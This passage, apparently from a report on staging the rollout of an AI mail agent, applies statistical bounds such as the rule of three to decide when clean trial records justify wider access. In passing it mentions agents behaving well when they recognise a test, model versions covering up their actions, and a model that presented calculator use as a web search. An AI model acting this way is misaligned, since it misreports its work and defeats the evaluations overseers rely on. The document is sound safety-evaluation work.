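Staff may also bypass the rules. Google found that engineers avoid processes they find too burdensome, especially when a deadline is near. An employee who is tired of approving drafts could run the new agent on a laptop, where it would have the employee's own login. An AI company can prevent much of this because it runs the servers that the model needs. It can configure them to accept requests for an early snapshot only from the test machines, and still let staff use the released version elsewhere.

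Strict stages can also hide the failures the company is looking for. An agent that can only write drafts cannot send the same reply 40 times, and one that recognises the restrictions as signs of a test may behave unusually well. Giving the agent full permissions in the invented account partly makes up for this. When a failure first appears in stage 6, the team should work out which earlier stage could have revealed it and change that stage. If snapshots repeatedly pass a stage without any findings while later stages keep revealing faults, the company should make the earlier stage harder or drop it.

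## How much trouble-free use justifies the next stage

Under the protocol for the mail agent, a snapshot advances when volunteers find few errors or none. But a snapshot may make no errors in a week only because a week is short. Before widening its access, the team needs to know how error-prone the snapshot could be and still have the same clean record.

Surgeons face this problem with new operations. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, examined published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Using the rule of three, which Hanley had described in 1983, Eypasch calculated that the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest.

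### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single action fails in a particular way. If the actions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances for another, the chance that n actions in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. A higher p makes a clean record less likely. The team looks for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

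Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This value is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a trial of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The approximation is good even for small trials. For 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

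With 30,000 clean actions, the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. Lowering it to 2 in a million takes 1.5 million clean actions. Anthropic published the same two rates as upper limits for unwanted behaviour in Mythos Preview, but got them from monitoring, not from clean trials.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If an old snapshot has 300,000 clean actions and a new one has 30,000, the new one's bound is ten times higher, even though the new one may well be safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such bounds can be counterproductive when people use them in later predictions and decisions, and recommends also using what they knew before the trial.

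### Three failures the company can afford

At a failure rate of 3/n, n actions produce three failures on average, so a trial large enough to rule out a certain failure rate is also large enough for a snapshot with that rate to fail about three times. The company doesn't know in advance whether it has such a snapshot, so it should run the trial only if it can tolerate about three failures of that kind. Such a snapshot also has about a 35% chance of failing four or more times. A team that notices the first failure at once can stop the trial, but many of an agent's mistakes are discovered only days later.

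The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. According to *Certified Control* (2021), they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Cars that were only as safe as human drivers would have about three fatal accidents over that distance.

The size of a trial therefore limits how much access the agent can have in it. A company can let an agent write 30,000 drafts to find out whether it gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, because three bad drafts do almost no harm. But it can't let the agent send 30,000 messages freely to find out whether it leaks medical reports that often, if three leaks would be unacceptable. The company has to count the same mistake at a stage where little harm results, such as in drafts that a volunteer can delete.

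Small trials are safer but provide less evidence. In the sending stage described earlier, ten volunteers' agents could each send five meeting confirmations a day, or 1,000 in total over 20 working days. A month without errors would give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the error rate. If the company then gave the same ability to 1,000 employees, a snapshot with that error rate would send 15 wrong confirmations a day. That may be tolerable for a fixed message about a meeting room, but not for letters to customers.

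Aviation expands the use of new aircraft in similar steps. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that flight tests before certification need only justify confidence in, say, the first six months of service with a small number of aircraft. Trouble-free service in that period then supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* how large the next step can be, given how confident the developer was beforehand that the system had no dangerous fault. A developer who was 82% confident can, after a period of use without a mishap, be at least 95% confident of getting through the same amount of use again without one. A developer who was 92% confident can be that sure about five times as much use.

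An AI company can't justify such confidence in an agent. Bishop and colleagues don't expect it even for self-driving cars on public roads, whose software is complex and relies on machine learning. They think it may be plausible for a very simple safety monitor in a controlled environment. The closest equivalent here is the gateway, a small program that checks recipients against a list and is simple enough for engineers to inspect thoroughly.

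### Twenty failures a day

Suppose the company gives the mail agent to 1,000 employees, each agent takes 200 actions a day, and 1 action in 10,000 fails. These numbers are invented, as are the costs and limits below. Together, the agents take 200,000 actions a day, of which 20 fail. They would reach 30,000 actions in little more than an hour of an eight-hour day, so evidence and harm would both accumulate quickly.

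How much 20 failures cost depends on what the agents are allowed to do:

| Type of action | Cost of 20 failures a day |
|---|---|
| Drafts | Employees spend two minutes correcting each one, or 40 minutes in total |
| Deletions with a delay | Employees restore 18, but nobody notices the other two in time, so about 40 a month become permanent |
| Sent messages | About 400 wrong messages go out each month, and nobody can take them back |

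The company might accept one wrong draft in 1,000, one wrong deletion in 10,000, and two messages in a million that disclose something confidential. By the rule of three, it would need 3,000 clean drafts, 30,000 clean deletions and 1.5 million clean messages.

A single limit on the average failure rate would hide differences in how much harm failures do. Suppose one snapshot makes 20 mistakes in 200,000 actions, all of them misfiled newsletters. Another makes 12 in the same number of actions, but two are leaked contracts. The second snapshot has the better average but does far more harm. If the company sets a separate limit for leaks, it calculates the leak rate using only the actions that could have caused a leak.

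The records must therefore also show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They showed mathematically that if the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously. A mail-agent test would have the same problem if volunteers could report that the agent had made a mistake but not what kind.

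### What can make a clean record misleading

An agent's actions are rarely independent. If it misunderstands a request at the start of a session, it may get everything after that wrong. Suppose 30,000 clean actions came from 150 sessions of 200 actions each. If mistakes affect whole sessions, the team has only 150 independent trials, and the bound is 3/150, or 2% of sessions. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks that workplace agents create, allows for this in its margins of error by resampling its 76 original tasks as whole units, each with all the test cases derived from it. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation if mishaps are rare, but a team can avoid relying on it by counting sessions or users as well as actions.

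The bound also applies only to the mix of work in the trial. If an agent fails only when it handles attachments, and attachments appear in 1% of employees' tasks but 20% of customers' tasks, its failure rate will be 20 times as high with customers. Anthropic similarly says that early versions of Mythos Preview may cover up their actions at a higher rate in other kinds of use. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a car tested only in summer, whose record is a poor guide to winter driving.

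Another problem is that a failure nobody notices goes into the record as a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a finding of no harm. Suppose the volunteers and the monitoring software together notice half of all failures. After 30,000 actions with no known failure, the team can say only that noticeable failures happen at most once in 10,000 actions. The true failure rate could be twice as high, or 1 in 5,000. If the team notices a share d of failures and finds none in n actions, the upper bound on the true rate is 3/(d × n).

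If volunteers notice only half of the failures, the team needs 60,000 actions to get the bound back to 1 in 10,000. A snapshot with that failure rate would fail about six times in such a trial, and about three of the failures would go unnoticed, so the company must be able to tolerate all six. The team can estimate the detection rate, d, by planting errors, but it needs many of them. If volunteers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as low as about 27%, which would make the bound nearly four times as high as the one the simple rule gives.

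### When the snapshot changes

A clean record is evidence about the snapshot that produced it. *Certified Control* takes the strict view that any change to a self-driving car's code invalidates the statistical evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) assumes that a major change, such as thoroughly retraining the car's machine-learning component, gives the car a new failure rate. Bishop and colleagues would still count the earlier evidence if the developer showed convincingly that the change had not made the car less safe.

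Evidence from an old setting can still help a little after a move to a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a self-driving car moves to a setting with fewer difficult situations. After 200 clean tests in the new setting, an assessor could be 84.4% confident in the car's safety. Adding 1,000 clean tests from the old setting raised that to about 89.9%. More old tests made little further difference, whereas new tests raised confidence much faster.

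It is hard to show that a new agent snapshot is no worse than the last, as the differences between versions of Mythos Preview showed. It is safer to restart the count with each snapshot, but this limits how much trouble-free use any snapshot can accumulate. If 50 employees' agents each take 200 actions a day and a new snapshot arrives every ten working days, each snapshot takes at most 100,000 actions. Even with no incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate would be 3 in 100,000.

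Frequent snapshots also give the company more chances to pass the trial by luck. A snapshot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of finishing the trial without a failure. If the company tests 20 such snapshots, on average one will pass, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A team that discards each snapshot after a failure and releases the first with a clean record should therefore report how many it tried.

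### What a comparison with the old version adds

Running the old version alongside the new one in a canary release is useful because failure rates can vary a lot even when the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT models (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The rates often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

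A canary comparison works well for common errors. If the old version gets 2% of drafts wrong and the new one gets 4% wrong, about 900 drafts from each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the error rates are 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, the same test needs about 180,000 actions from each version. By then the old version would have failed about 18 times and the new one about 36 times.

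Smaller comparisons of rare failures can easily mislead. With 10,000 actions each, the old version would fail once on average and the new one twice, but in about 39% of such trials the new version would fail no more often than the old one. Comparisons also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. They are therefore a good way to check drafts and reversible changes, but a company that relied on them to detect a difference in leak rates would have to tolerate dozens of leaks.

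### Evidence beyond the count

A team can learn much more from the same number of runs by testing for known failures. Suppose an agent can delete a shared folder only in tasks that involve tidying up, which make up 1 in 1,000 of its tasks. In 30,000 ordinary tasks, it would face that choice only about 30 times. If the team instead builds 3,000 realistic tidying tasks and the agent handles them all correctly, the bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 for those tasks and 1 in a million for its work overall. This works only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and the failure doesn't occur anywhere else.

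The team can also give the agent the same task many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely each of a small set of requests was to produce a harmful answer, including requests that usually produced a safe one. It then used the riskiest requests to predict the worst result in a much larger set. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough for a warning but not for a limit of 1 in 10,000. The tests used models that are now old, and the forecasts can't account for kinds of requests missing from the original set.

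Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. For the mail agent, they include messages that the gateway refuses to send and deletions that a volunteer cancels during the delay. A sudden rise is a good reason to stop and investigate. A low count is harder to interpret. Volunteers may be cancelling fewer deletions because they have stopped checking, and the number of near misses per real harm may be unknown. In figures from *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), the rate at which self-driving cars handed control to a human differed from the rate of fatal accidents by a factor of about 100,000.

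Replaying past sessions can supply many test sessions without putting anyone's mailbox at risk. Williams and colleagues point out that testing an unreleased model on live systems can cause the harm that the test was meant to predict. They therefore replayed parts of about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. Another model simulated the tools' responses, using the original code, records of earlier responses and read-only access to some services. When a third model had to pick the real version from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart. When the simulation lacked those aids, the third model chose it only 11.6% of the time.

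OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its replay forecasts for ChatGPT were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of about 21. Replay predicted that 1.7 of every 100,000 responses would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search; the true figure was 35.2. With an error that large, a predicted rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean a true rate of about 1 in 500.

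OpenAI also says that its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, or 5 times in a million. Replay of this kind therefore couldn't confirm that the mail agent meets its limit of 2 leaks in a million messages. Staff use couldn't confirm it safely either, since a snapshot at that limit would leak about three times in the 1.5 million messages needed. Even after a long clean record, the company would have to keep the gateway's fixed messages and list of permitted recipients, because these prevent leaks without anyone having to know the agent's leak rate.
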